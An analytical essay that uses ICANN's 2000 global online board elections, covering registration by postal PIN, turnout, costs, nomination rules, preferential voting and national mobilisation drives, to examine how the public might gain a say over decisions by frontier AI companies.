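# What ICANN's global online elections teach about democratic control of AI

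## What ICANN governed, and what public control of AI would mean

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private Californian nonprofit that has coordinated the names and numbers of the internet since 1998. Its decisions affect people all over the world who had no part in choosing it. The same is true of the companies that build the most capable AI models. ICANN is a useful comparison because in October 2000 it let internet users worldwide elect five of its directors online. It abolished such elections two years later.

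Most experience of public control comes from states. A state has a territory, a list of citizens and courts that can enforce the result of a vote. ICANN had none of these when it tried to give users a voice, and an AI company with users around the world has none either.

### The domain name system

ICANN describes the names and numbers it coordinates as the internet's "address book". Every computer on the internet has a number, which the network uses to deliver messages. People remember names more easily, so the domain name system translates names into numbers. Names form a hierarchy that runs from right to left, starting with a top-level domain such as .com, .org or the country code .de. A registry keeps the list of names under each top-level domain. The root is above the registries, and in 1998 it consisted of thirteen servers that held the list of all top-level domains. To find a site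 whose name ends in .org, a computer first queries a root server for the machines that handle .org, then queries those machines for the particular name.

Whoever controls the root list therefore decides which top-level domains exist for nearly everyone online. This also gives them bargaining power over the firms that sell names, because a registry outside the root has very little to sell. The market is large, with 401.6 million names registered at the end of the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026) from Verisign, the company that runs .com.

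The system grew up without a governing institution. Jon Postel, who began as a graduate student in Los Angeles, kept the early lists under contracts with the US Defense Department's research agency. From the end of 1992 a private firm, Network Solutions, registered names in .com, .net and .org under an agreement with the US National Science Foundation. By 1998 the US government wanted to withdraw. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, gave the reasons in a policy statement usually called the White Paper, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998). Customers resented the lack of competition in registration. Trademark owners were fighting the holders of domain names. A growing share of users lived outside the United States and wanted a say in running the system. Names had also become so valuable that the choice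 of new top-level domains could no longer be left to people "not formally accountable to the Internet community".

The White Paper had no force of law. It invited the private sector to form a new nonprofit corporation, which the government offered to recognise and hand the work over to. Four principles were to guide the transfer: stability, competition, private "bottom-up" coordination, and representation. A few commenters preferred the United Nations or the International Telecommunication Union. NTIA answered that neither governments acting as sovereigns nor intergovernmental bodies should take part in management, though they could advise.

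Most people have only a faint say in international bodies, through their governments. Since governments were not to run ICANN, people's say in it depended entirely on the principle of representation. NTIA wanted the new organisation to "derive legitimacy from the participation of key stakeholders", including users.

### Nine seats out of nineteen

NTIA's first draft of the plan, the Green Paper of January 1998, proposed a board of fifteen, with seven seats for internet users. Most commenters who disliked the allocation wanted more seats for their own group. NTIA concluded that no division would satisfy everybody and left the exact numbers to the organisers.

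The organisers settled on a board of nineteen. Under ICANN's *Bylaws* (1998), three "supporting organisations", one each for addresses, domain names and technical protocols, would nominate three directors each. Members of the corporation would elect nine "At Large" directors, and the president would hold the last seat. The designers saw two communities with a stake in the system, technical and commercial interests on one side and individual users on the other, and divided eighteen seats equally between them, according to the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* by the Carter Center, an American organisation that later monitored ICANN's vote. Neither side had a majority, so if they voted as blocs, the president would decide.

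Government officials could not be directors. At least one director had to come from each of five world regions, and no region could supply more than half of the At Large directors. The bylaws also required every director to act in the interests of the corporation, and not as the representative of a constituency. That rule fits awkwardly with the idea of seats for users, because users would choose nine directors but could not instruct them.

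The nine At Large directors were to be elected by a membership that did not yet exist. In a letter to the US government on 6 November 1998, ICANN's interim chairman, Esther Dyson, conceded that nobody, including the drafters of the bylaws, had devised a membership that people generally accepted as appropriate and practical (NTIA 1998). An earlier draft of the bylaws had let the board choose some other arrangement if no workable membership proved possible. The board removed that clause after objections from critics, including an informal coalition called the Boston Working Group. Dyson now described the board as having an "unconditional mandate" to create a membership that would elect the nine, and she promised that the board would not amend the provision away.

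Until then, nine appointed directors held the At Large seats, and the bylaws gave them the job of designing the election that would replace them. Many people in internet circles already thought these directors had been chosen through a closed process, and some questioned whether the first board was legitimate.

### Whether an address book needs voters

A sceptic could argue that if ICANN merely coordinates technical parameters, engineers should run it, and the public has no more need to elect its directors than to elect the people who assign house numbers. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study, a group of researchers and advocacy organisations from several continents, gave two answers to this argument in *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001).

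The first answer was that expertise does not remove the need for accountability. Air traffic control is at least as arcane as the domain name system, and experts run it, but they answer to elected officials whom the public can replace if aeroplanes collide. The second answer, to which the group gave more weight, was that much of ICANN's work was plainly policy, on which engineers have no special authority. ICANN had chosen which new top-level domains to create and who would run them, and each award was a lucrative franchise. It had set up a procedure for disputes between trademark owners and domain name holders, which meant deciding whose interests to protect and who would pay. It also regulated through private contracts, which set terms on competition and on the permitted uses of new domains.

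Some people feared that elections would give ICANN too much legitimacy. An elected board might start to see itself as a legislature and make policy on privacy, taxation or website content. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study replied that keeping a body illegitimate is a poor way to restrain it, and that ICANN should instead bind itself to a narrow mission. This is sensible, but it relies on the same board to restrain itself, and the group itself complained that ICANN amended its bylaws too casually.

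### Who decides about frontier AI

A frontier AI decision is a choice about how to train, release, restrict or set the behaviour of the most capable AI models. The executives and boards of a few companies now make these choices, within whatever limits regulators set. For example, in November 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company, which makes the Claude models, had delayed a training run (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

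In the United States those limits have been loose. In November 2025, CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for four layers of controls and auditing. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026) judged in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it made self-regulation official. The layers include outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, but neither gives the general public a role.

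In a television interview recounted by Fortune (2025), Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei answered that no one had, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed, and that its size depends on the choices of those who build the technology and the societies that govern it. The essay describes steps his company has already taken and outlines the legislation he would like. If he is right that the risk depends on these choices, it matters a great deal who makes them.

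ICANN and AI companies have different origins, which limits the comparison between them. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study placed organisations on a spectrum from purely private businesses to government agencies, and argued that the case for a public voice grows stronger towards the government end. ICANN was somewhere in the middle because it was legally private but had taken over its functions from the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic took over no government functions and built their own products with investors' money, so by origin they belong near the private end. The argument for public control of their decisions therefore has to rest on the effects of those decisions, not on the companies' origins.

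The other difference is that ICANN could force almost nobody to obey it. Anyone can set up a rival root, and the group pointed out that the world would follow ICANN only as long as its decisions seemed fair, so ICANN needed legitimacy to function at all. An AI company can train and release a model as long as it has money, chips, customers and the tolerance of regulators. It has less to lose from going without public consent, and so less reason to ask for it.

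### Legitimacy, capture and who turns up

A body is legitimate when people have good reason to accept its right to decide, even if they dislike the decision. For example, people who voted for the losing party usually still pay the taxes that the winners set. People can mistakenly feel that a body is legitimate, for instance after a skilful publicity campaign, so surveys of public trust are evidence of legitimacy but do not prove it.

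Capture is control of a process by an organised interest, a country, its sponsor, or the body the process is meant to check. In 1998, NTIA asked for safeguards against "capture by a self-interested faction" and suggested that requiring very large majorities, or even consensus, might help. The Carter Center recalled that when ICANN planned its vote, the worry was that a company or a well-organised single-issue group could mobilise enough supporters to sweep the seats. Capture can also come from within, when a board writes the rules for its own replacement or a company commissions a public consultation on its own conduct. This kind of capture requires far fewer people.

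Turnout is the number of votes cast divided by the number of people in a chosen group of possible voters, and the choice of group can change the figure greatly. If a town has 15,000 adults, of whom 10,000 have registered and 6,000 vote, turnout is 60% of registered voters but 40% of adults. In a worldwide vote, far more people may be able to register than actually do, so a turnout figure means very little unless the group is given.

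Low turnout is a bigger problem when the people who take part differ from those who don't, as they usually do. Self-selection means that anyone who chooses to can take part, as with callers to a radio phone-in, and it over-represents people with strong feelings, spare time or something to gain. Random selection means choosing participants by lottery, usually with a correction so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and region. Courts in many countries choose jurors by lottery. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) counts low participation and poor representation among the longstanding problems of democracy in general, not just on the internet.

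### Five tests

Any method of giving the public a say, whether a vote, a poll or an assembly, has to answer five questions.

1. Entitlement: who has the right to take part, and on what grounds? In a national election adult citizens may vote, while a foreigner who has lived in the country for twenty years usually may not. ICANN had no such law to lean on. Its electorate could have been everyone who owned a domain name or everyone who went online, and NTIA's idea of a "user" covered businesses as well as individuals. AI makes the question harder, since a model can affect people who have never touched one.

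2. Identity: is each participant one real person, taking part once? At a polling station a clerk crosses the voter's name off the register, so that nobody can use it again. Online there is no clerk, and often no register.

3. Representativeness: how closely do the people who take part resemble the people whom the decision affects? If pensioners vote at twice the rate of students, the result will lean towards pensioners even though both groups had the same right to vote.

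4. Independence: who can steer the result, through the question, the candidates, the information or the rules? A governing party that redraws the boundaries of electoral districts can keep its majority while losing votes. In a public consultation the equivalent power often lies with the sponsor, who usually sets the question as well as paying the bills.

5. Effect: does anything change because of the result? A prime minister who loses a general election leaves office, whereas a parliament may ignore an advisory referendum. Uptake is what the responsible authority or company actually does with the result, which can fall well short of what it promised.

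The tests can conflict. A polling station that demands photo identification does better on identity, but may do worse on representativeness if the people without a passport or driving licence are mostly poor or old. A sponsor that promises in advance to obey the result gives the process real effect, but also gives every organised interest a reason to try to capture it.

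## How ICANN registered a worldwide electorate in 2000

Any internet user aged 16 or over could vote in ICANN's election if they registered and had an email address and a permanent postal address, HPCwire (2000) reported. Members had to be individuals, not companies. They did not have to own a domain name or know anything about the system. Membership was free because ICANN had a grant from the American Markle Foundation, which also paid for the Carter Center's monitoring.

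Verifying identity was harder. One person can open fifty email accounts for free, so ICANN decided to mail every applicant a letter. That decision caused much of what later went wrong and accounted for nearly half the election's cost.

### From web form to ballot

Registration ran from 25 February to 31 July 2000. Applicants entered their name, email address and home address on ICANN's website. If ICANN approved an application, it emailed the applicant a member number and a password, and sent a personal identification number (PIN) by post. The applicant then had to return to the website and enter all three. ICANN called this step activation, and only people who completed it by 8 September could vote.

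ICANN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2000) said that ICANN would send no more than one PIN reminder, because of postage costs, and would not give out PINs by telephone. If the post office returned an applicant's letter, the application became invalid. ICANN also promised to audit the membership database for multiple and fraudulent registrations. It admitted that the system was "not foolproof", but expected it to prevent fraud on any significant scale.

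Members voted from 1 to 10 October on a website run by election.com, a New York company. They entered their number, password and PIN again and ranked the candidates for their region. ICANN had promised to keep members' details private, so it gave election.com only an encrypted list of PINs. The company's computers had to check each voter with ICANN's computers before accepting a vote.

ICANN opened registration in February, before it had settled what members would elect. The initial plan was for members to choose a council, which would then choose directors. Two weeks later, at a board meeting in Cairo, advocacy groups attacked this indirect scheme and the board dropped it, according to the Carter Center. Under a compromise, members would directly elect five of the nine At Large directors, one from each world region, and four of the appointed directors would stay on for up to two years. The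 board approved the detailed rules only in July, when registration was about to close.

### Servers for a hundred people a day

The board had mainly feared that very few people would register. In November 1999 it set a minimum of 5,000 members for holding an election. Informally, ICANN expected at most about 20,000 registrants, and the Carter Center found that ICANN had based its staffing, budget and computer systems on that estimate.

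ICANN's president, Mike Roberts, told the board that the servers could handle about 100 registrations a day, with peaks of up to 500, according to the NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001). At 100 a day, the 158 days of registration would have produced about 15,800 members. The servers' capacity therefore matched the forecast, but the forecast was wrong.

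ICANN's press releases (2000) show that it had received nearly 15,000 applications by 9 May, twelve weeks before registration closed, against a target of 5,000 to 10,000. By the July board meeting about 1,000 people a day were applying, and up to 2,000 on the busiest days, and the servers were failing frequently. Roberts said that the system was difficult to upgrade. ICANN upgraded it anyway, and on the busiest day it took 24,310 registrations, more than 240 times the planned daily load. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study dates this peak to 25 June, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the July meeting. The Carter Center places the surge in the final days of registration, so 25 July is more likely.

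Even the enlarged system could not keep up, and ICANN admitted on the day registration closed that an unknown number of people had tried to register and given up. Activist groups had asked for an extension, but ICANN refused because a delay would have made it impossible to hold the election that year. The Carter Center's monitor, Chuck Costello, was not inclined to excuse the planning, since he and others had warned well in advance that interest might surge.

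The overload hit people who registered late, and the late surge came mainly from Asia and the Pacific. It is therefore doubtful that the overload affected all groups of voters equally. Election monitors usually forgive technical faults more readily than deliberate exclusion because they assume that faults affect all groups alike.

The voting site had problems too. In the first twelve hours, about 2,800 members got an error message when they tried to vote, because election.com's software could not get a valid reply from ICANN's encryption routine. ICANN emailed them once it had fixed the fault, and 2,685 returned and voted. After another breakdown in the final hour, the organisers kept the polls open for an extra half hour. Election.com later said that it would never again run an election in which it did not manage the voter list. The first-day fault lost at most about 115 votes because ICANN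 knew whom it had turned away, whereas it had no such list of the people who had failed to register in July.

### From 176,837 registrations to 34,035 votes

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study counted 176,837 registrations. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee, which ICANN set up to review the idea of user representation, reported 176,849 in its *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001). ICANN removed 33,043 records as invalid, which left 143,806.

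The committee attributed these removals to "real or suspected fraud", but the breakdown in the NGO and Academic ICANN Study suggests more innocent causes. Duplicates made up 9% of all registrations, returned letters 6%, bounced emails 2% and badly formatted entries another 2%. About half of the removals were therefore due to faulty contact details or faulty forms. Some of the duplicates may also have come from honest applicants who filled in the form again after the server stalled.

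ICANN and the Carter Center also both use the figure of 158,000 registrants, which comes from a preliminary count that ICANN published on 31 July. The totals for the five regions in that count add up to 158,593. Neither organisation explains how this figure relates to the larger one. Most likely, ICANN had already removed duplicates and badly formatted entries, but not yet the people whose letters or emails would bounce. The numbers roughly fit this explanation. The preliminary count is about 18,000 below the full total, and duplicates and badly formatted entries came to about 19,000. The count of valid records is about 15,000 lower again, and bounced letters and emails came to about 14,000.

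Of the 143,806 people with valid records, 53% activated their membership. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) gives the number as 76,183. The official election results use 76,502, with no explanation for the extra 319, so ICANN's published turnout rates are very slightly lower than the ones below.

| Region | Applications (preliminary) | Activated members | Votes | Applicants who activated | Activated members who voted |
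|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 315 | 130 | 40% | 41% |
| Asia-Pacific | 93,782 | 38,246 | 17,745 | 41% | 46% |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,442 | 11,309 | 65% | 48% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,548 | 1,402 | 55% | 40% |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,632 | 3,449 | 49% | 32% |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,183 | 34,035 | 48% | 45% |

Activation shifted the electorate from Asia-Pacific towards Europe. Asia-Pacific accounted for 59% of applications but only half of activated members, while Europe's share rose from 23% to 31%. If Asia-Pacific applicants had activated their memberships at the European rate, the region would have had about 23,000 more members.

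Letters may have failed to arrive, or registration drives, notably in Japan, may have signed up people who did not care enough to finish. The totals cannot separate these explanations. Members in Asia-Pacific who did activate voted at almost the same rate as Europeans, but this is only weak evidence that undelivered letters were the cause, since activation would have filtered out indifferent people in both regions.

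### Four turnout figures

ICANN announced that close to 45% of activated members had voted. An executive at election.com compared this with the company's usual 13–18% turnout in private-sector elections, and partly credited the internet for the difference. The comparison favors ICANN because its activated members had already filled in a form, waited for a letter and gone back to a website, so they were unusually keen. An ordinary association counts everyone on its membership list, including people who joined years ago and ignore the ballot. Even among ICANN's activated members, more than half didn't vote.

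Turnout was 24% of valid records. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with other private elections, and it is still above election.com's usual range. But the nonvoters include both people who lost interest and people whose PIN never came, so the figure doesn't measure apathy.

Only 19% of all registrations led to a vote. This understates participation, because a person who registered three times counts as three registrations but could properly cast only one vote. The figure also leaves out people whom the overloaded servers turned away, who can't be counted but would lower it. It is best read as a measure of the drop-off between the first registration form and the final vote.

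The At-Large Study Committee put the number of internet users at about 400 million. On that basis turnout was 0.0085%, or roughly one user in 12,000, and the committee asked whether such an election could meet the democratic standards it had set for itself. The figure is weak evidence of whether people wanted a vote, because most users had surely never heard of this one. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study received complaints from every region about the near absence of voter education. Some of the 400 million were also under 16 and therefore too young to register.

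Still, the 34,035 people who voted are the group that matters for representativeness, and they selected themselves. A random sample that large could have been plenty, since pollsters can describe a country fairly well with one or two thousand people. We also can't say in much detail how these voters differed from other users. NAIS's *Interim Report* (2001), an earlier publication by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, criticized the turnout data for being available only in aggregate, with no usable breakdown by nationality or other traits.

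### What the letters proved

When someone entered a PIN, ICANN learned that they had access to both the mail at a certain address and a certain email account. This check blocked invented addresses and made registering thousands of fictitious people slow and laborious.

The PIN letter did not prove that each member was a different person. ICANN had to accept several members at one address because families live together, so a cheat could invent a few relatives and open an email account for each. Costello thought that people who tried this "would not find it too difficult to defeat the controls", and that an organised group might do it on a large enough scale to change a result. The letter also did not prove anyone's age or show who used the PIN. Someone in Asia apparently registered people in batches, and whoever collected their PINs could have voted for them.

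Kent Crispin, who gave ICANN technical support during the election, reported that in late June the staff noticed by chance that 1,500 registrations had come from a single internet address, apparently in Japan. This looked suspicious but could have had an innocent explanation, such as a large office sharing one address. ICANN had no way to check and accepted all 1,500. Crispin also found outside websites that passed registrations on to ICANN, some of them in languages that nobody on the staff could read. He pointed out that people using these sites may not have known they were registering to vote.

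The amount of fraud is unknown. NAIS could not estimate it because ICANN had either not collected the necessary data or not made it available. There is also no evidence that fraud decided any of the five seats. According to the Carter Center, the system ran largely on good faith, and some would argue that its real protection was that too few people cared enough about ICANN to steal the election. An election with more at stake could not rely on this lack of interest.

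The letters kept out some honest people. By August 2001 post offices had returned 9,721 of them, 92% from countries in Asia. ICANN had addressed every letter in the Latin alphabet, which the Carter Center thought had probably made delivery harder in places where mail is rarely addressed that way. Poor postal services and incomplete addresses caused further losses. The July surge also delayed the mailing, and the last letters went out only on 7 August, a month before the activation deadline.

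The problem was most visible in China, which supplied 33,670 of the 158,000 applications, about a fifth. Mao Wei, director of China's domain name registry, estimated that no more than 10% of the Chinese users who tried to register and vote had succeeded. He blamed the language and the complexity of the process, so postal mail was not the only cause.

The number of returned letters is also only a minimum for the number that failed to arrive, because lost letters leave no record. After the election, ICANN (2000) invited people who had been unable to join, activate or vote to describe the problem by email, but such an appeal mostly reaches people who can find and read the website.

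### Ten dollars a vote

The election cost about $350,000, according to a paper by Roberts that the ICANN At-Large Study Committee quotes. That is roughly $2.40 for each valid record, $4.60 for each activated member and $10.28 for each vote. About $150,000, or 43%, was spent on printing and posting the PIN letters, at around a dollar each. Most of the rest went on fixed costs such as software, hardware, translation and the contract with election.com.

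These figures are too low because ICANN charged none of its overheads to the project and professionals donated several hundred hours of work. Roberts thought the recorded cost was 25% to 50% below the full cost. The committee gave a range of $10.28 to $15.43 per vote, apparently by adding up to 50% to the recorded cost. But if the recorded cost was only half the full cost, the top of the range should be more than $20.

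Ten or twenty dollars a vote may be tolerable for an electorate of 34,000, but the committee worried that the letters would become unaffordable as the electorate grew. At a dollar each, letters to 1% of the world's 400 million internet users would have cost about $4 million, more than eleven times the cost of the entire 2000 election.

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study looked at the same procedure and recommended keeping it. It considered an online form with confirmation by post inconvenient, but a reasonable compromise between security and openness when no worldwide system for proving identity online existed. The two groups disagreed partly about how many people would want to join. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study had in mind an organisation of interested users, which could afford a dollar a head, while the committee feared having to register and verify even a small percentage of everyone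 with an email address. ICANN's own experience was little help in choosing between these forecasts, because its last forecast had been wrong by a factor of almost nine.

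## How candidates were chosen and who could swing the vote

ICANN's members could vote only for people on the ballot. A nominating committee, which the board appointed in May 2000, picked some of the candidates, and others got on by collecting endorsements from members in their region. ICANN capped each region's ballot at seven names, so every candidate the committee picked left one fewer place for candidates seeking endorsements.

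### Two routes to the ballot

The committee heard from more than 400 people and announced 18 nominees at the end of July. Internet News' *ICANN Taps Nominees* lists five for Europe, four each for Asia-Pacific and North America, three for Latin America and two for Africa. The committee never explained why Europe got five and Africa two, and the NGO and Academic ICANN Study called it opaque and basically unaccountable.

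In August another 161 people put their own names forward. Under ICANN's *Rules for 2000 At Large Director Selection Process* (2000), they needed endorsements from 2% of their region's activated members or from 20 members, whichever was more, and the endorsers had to live in at least two countries. Each member could endorse only one person. Candidates had no access to the membership list, so they relied on a page on ICANN's website, its weekly reminder emails and any publicity they could get themselves.

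ICANN's first draft of the rules required member-nominated candidates to win endorsements from 10% of their region's members. User groups protested, and the Election Committee, a seven-member panel that the board had asked to work out the voting rules, recommended 2% instead. *Statistics for North America* (Bertola, 2000) reports that only a fifth of North American members endorsed anybody. Karl Auerbach, an engineer at Cisco Systems, came first there with 634 endorsements (ICANN, *North America Region Candidates for Member-Nomination*), or about 6% of the region's members. At 10% he would have needed about 1,070, which was half of all the endorsements made in the region. He might have campaigned harder to reach a higher target, but on these figures the original rule would have kept the eventual winner off the ballot.

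The cap caused the most resentment in Europe, where the committee's five nominees left two places for more than 70 hopefuls. Nearly all the Europeans contacted by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study disapproved of what they saw as a decision "to stuff the ballot with corporate candidates". The cap did not exclude anyone who had reached 2%. In North America, for example, the fourth-placed hopeful had only 117 of the 214 endorsements needed. But more people might have reached 2% without the cap, because ICANN displayed running totals during the endorsement period, and members who knew that only two places were free had little reason to keep backing somebody in fifth place.

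The narrowest miss was in Asia-Pacific, where Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan collected 765 endorsements, three short of the 768 that ICANN required. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study could not account for the 768, since 2% of the region's 38,246 activated members comes to 765. ICANN probably used the larger of its two membership counts, which gives Asia-Pacific 38,397 members, and 2% of that, rounded up, is 768. The thresholds in the other four regions fit the larger count too. The small discrepancy between the two counts therefore seems to have kept Wu off the ballot.

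Nine people got through by endorsement. The five ballots therefore had 27 names in all, and the committee had chosen two-thirds of them.

### Counting preferences

The Election Committee expected so many candidates that the leader might get only 20–25% of the vote. It wanted winners to have majority support, but ICANN did not want to pay for a second round, so the committee offered the board two single-round systems. One was approval voting, in which members vote for as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most votes wins. The board chose the other, preferential voting, in which members rank the candidates. One company that had bid to run the election dropped out because its software could not handle preferential voting.

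In preferential voting, members rank as many candidates as they wish. If nobody has more than half of the first preferences, the last-place candidate is eliminated and each of their ballots moves to the voter's next choice. This repeats until someone has a majority. In four regions, a candidate won a majority of first preferences, so only North America needed further counts.

North Americans cast 3,449 votes, so a majority was 1,725. Auerbach had 1,075 first preferences, Barbara Simons 771 and Lawrence Lessig 725, according to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000). The other four candidates shared the remaining 878. The first three to drop out were Harris Miller, Lyman Chapin and Donald Langenberg, all nominees of the committee. Even then nobody had a majority, and Emerson Tiller and Lessig also had to drop out before Auerbach beat Simons at the sixth count. (The Carter Center has him winning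 in the fifth round, probably because it counted the transfers, of which there were five.)

Simons started 304 votes behind Auerbach, and 1,603 people had put someone else first. If all of them had also ranked Simons or Auerbach, she would have needed 954 of their votes, about 60%, to win, and he would have needed 650. Ballots that ranked neither dropped out of the count, which raised the share of the remaining votes she needed.

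Preferential voting did not change the winner in any region, since Auerbach led from the start, but it may have changed how people voted. Auerbach, Simons, Lessig and Tiller all presented themselves as advocates for users. Their supporters could put their favourite first without helping an opponent, whereas in an ordinary election they would have had to guess which of the four had the best chance. However, hardly anyone in Asia or Latin America had come across the system before, and ICANN's explanations of it were long and complicated.

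| Region | Winner | Route to the ballot | First preferences | Share | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nii Quaynor (Ghana) | Committee | 67 | 52% | 66 |
| Asia-Pacific | Masanobu Katoh (Japan) | Committee | 13,913 | 78% | 8,873 |
| Europe | Andy Mueller-Maguhn (Germany) | Endorsement | almost 6,000 | 52% | 5,655 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Ivan Moura Campos (Brazil) | Committee | 946 | 67% | 702 |
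| North America | Karl Auerbach (United States) | Endorsement | 1,075 | 31%, majority after transfers | 1,725 |

Quaynor ran an internet company and administered Ghana's country domain. Moura Campos chaired Brazil's internet steering committee. Katoh headed the Washington office of Fujitsu, the Japanese computer maker. Candidates ran in the region where they were citizens, but members could vote only in the region where they lived, so Katoh, who lived in Maryland according to JPNIC's *Results of ICANN At Large Membership Election*, could not have voted for himself. The two who had needed endorsements were less comfortable colleagues for the existing directors. Mueller-Maguhn was the spokesman of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and Auerbach had called for ICANN's president and general counsel to resign.

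### One seat per region

Africa's 130 voters elected one director, as did Asia-Pacific's 17,745, so an African vote had about 136 times the weight of an Asia-Pacific one. Wu's 765 endorsements were not enough to get him onto the ballot, though they were more than twice the number of African members.

National constitutions also give small places extra weight. In the US Senate, Wyoming has as many seats as California, which has nearly 70 times as many people. But the United States also has the House of Representatives, where seats follow population. The Carter Center reports that the Election Committee expected a similar counterweight, because it assumed ICANN would later fill the four remaining user seats by a worldwide vote in which every ballot counted equally. Without that second vote, nothing offset the imbalance.

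The committee had little choice about using regions, because ICANN's bylaws required directors from all five and the supporting organisations had already filled their nine seats without any rule on geography. The users' seats therefore had to provide the regional balance. Candidates from Africa and Latin America would also have had little chance in a worldwide contest. Before the vote, FairVote objected in *ICANN to use IRV for worldwide election of board members* (2000) that single-seat regions would give highly disproportionate results, because 80% of the voters lived in two of them. A coalition that included Common Cause, an American open-government group, had asked for proportional representation instead.

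Some people also defended regions as a barrier to capture, since an organised group would have to win five separate contests to take all five seats. The results suggest that this was a good argument, though the Election Committee did not find it compelling. Katoh received 41% of the votes cast worldwide, but regional voting limited those voters to one seat. In a worldwide election for five seats under proportional representation, they could have won two. If every member had had five votes and the top five candidates had won, a disciplined bloc of that size might have taken all five.

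Voting by continent was meant to limit the influence of the United States, according to CBS News' *Critic Elected To Internet Board*. But North Americans cast only a tenth of the votes, and regional voting instead limited the influence of a Japanese bloc.

### Mobilisation in Japan and Germany

In March 2000, *ICANN's Global Elections* (Berman, Harshbarger and colleagues) warned that an election with millions of possible voters but a minimum of only 5,000 members was highly vulnerable to motivated groups.

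The clearest case of mass mobilisation was in Japan. Jun Murai, the only Japanese director, held one of the appointed seats, and many people feared that Japan would lose its place on the board if he left. The national domain registry proposed a campaign body, the Japan ICANN Forum, and the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications advised and strongly supported it. The forum opened a website with instructions in Japanese, and a banner on the front page of Yahoo! Japan linked to it. The campaign warned that the national interest could suffer without a Japanese director. Many of the forum's member companies emailed their employees, first to encourage them to register and later to tell them how to vote and for whom, according to the NGO and Academic ICANN Study. Registrations in Japan rose from 338 on 22 May to 20,261 by 19 July and 38,931 by the end of that month.

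Japan's registration drive drew a response from its neighbours. China's registrations rose from 71 on 19 July to 28,732 a week later. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study believed that China's network information centre had organised the response there, which included a prize draw for a free computer. Taiwan's registrations rose from 71 to more than 10,000 in the same week. Japan's numbers also made it harder for people from smaller countries to get onto the ballot, since every new member in the region raised the number of supporters needed to meet the 2% threshold. Japanese civil society groups objected to the drive by companies and the ministry, and backed Yukika Matsumoto, a board member of an activist network, as an alternative to Katoh, but she did not reach the threshold.

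Employers' instructions alone probably did not decide the seat. If 10,000 of Katoh's voters had not voted, he would still have had a majority, with 3,913 votes against 3,832 for everyone else combined. Of the Asia-Pacific members who told ICANN how they had heard about the election, just over a quarter answered "at work". This is only a rough guide because nearly half of the members did not answer and the figures cover the whole region. Still, it suggests that Katoh had many supporters whom no employer had recruited.

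Germans eventually made up 57% of Europe's registrations. *ICANN at-large members sorted by country, as of May 22* (McCullagh, 2000) described the German magazine *Der Spiegel* as running a kind of voter-registration campaign. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study suspected that people exaggerated the magazine's direct effect, because its articles on ICANN drew fewer readers than others and became rarer towards the deadline, when most people registered. Germany also had the largest and most active internet community in Europe, which did much of the organising.

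The three Germans on the European ballot together took about 81% of the vote, but they were real rivals. Mueller-Maguhn and the Berlin researcher Jeanette Hofmann had both collected endorsements, while the committee had nominated Winfried Schüller. German voters who wanted a German director still had to decide what kind. In Japan, by contrast, the companies and the ministry had settled on one candidate beforehand.

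Brazil followed the same pattern as Japan on a smaller scale. People from the government and the national domain registry took part in a late registration drive for Moura Campos. The drive helped give Brazil 80% of Latin America's registrations, which made the result fairly predictable.

### Where a few dozen votes were enough

A group can swing a vote without the help of newspapers or ministries if almost nobody else votes. In Africa, 20 endorsements were enough to get on the ballot and 66 votes to win a seat on the board, so the staff of one medium-sized office could have supplied both.

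Three voters could have changed who represented Africa. Quaynor won a majority with 67 votes, while two South Africans, Alan Levin and Calvin Browne, had 33 and 30. If three of Quaynor's voters had chosen Levin instead, Quaynor would have had 64 votes, short of a majority, and Browne would have been eliminated. Levin would then have won by 66 to 64 if all of Browne's supporters had ranked him second.

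There is no sign that anyone exploited this, but Africa's registrations did depend heavily on a few energetic individuals. Ghana and Benin had unusually many members for their size, which the NGO and Academic ICANN Study attributed to volunteers who recruited locally and, in Ghana, to help from an internet provider. That is thin support for a seat on a global board, but it is hard to blame the volunteers, since they were the only people publicizing the election.

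Observers most expected a corporate takeover in North America, where many large companies could have gathered 1,725 votes. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study found no evidence that any company or government had tried. One reason may be that companies already had seats through the supporting organisations and did not need the seats meant for users. However, the group conceded that ICANN's data were too poor to establish whether determined interests had captured any director in the election as a whole.

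### The board's grip on its own election

The board's supporters worried that outsiders would capture the election, while many of its critics worried that the board would capture it. In the candidate statement in *North America Region Nominee*, Tiller asked voters whether special interests would capture ICANN itself.

The board had several ways to steer the result. It appointed the committee that filled two-thirds of the ballot, and it approved the rules for the other candidates. ICANN's staff wrote many of the proposals and also advised the board whether to adopt them. ICANN refused to link to outside groups' voter guides from its members' site, and several of those groups complained. Since candidates could not contact members directly, ICANN controlled the main channel to voters.

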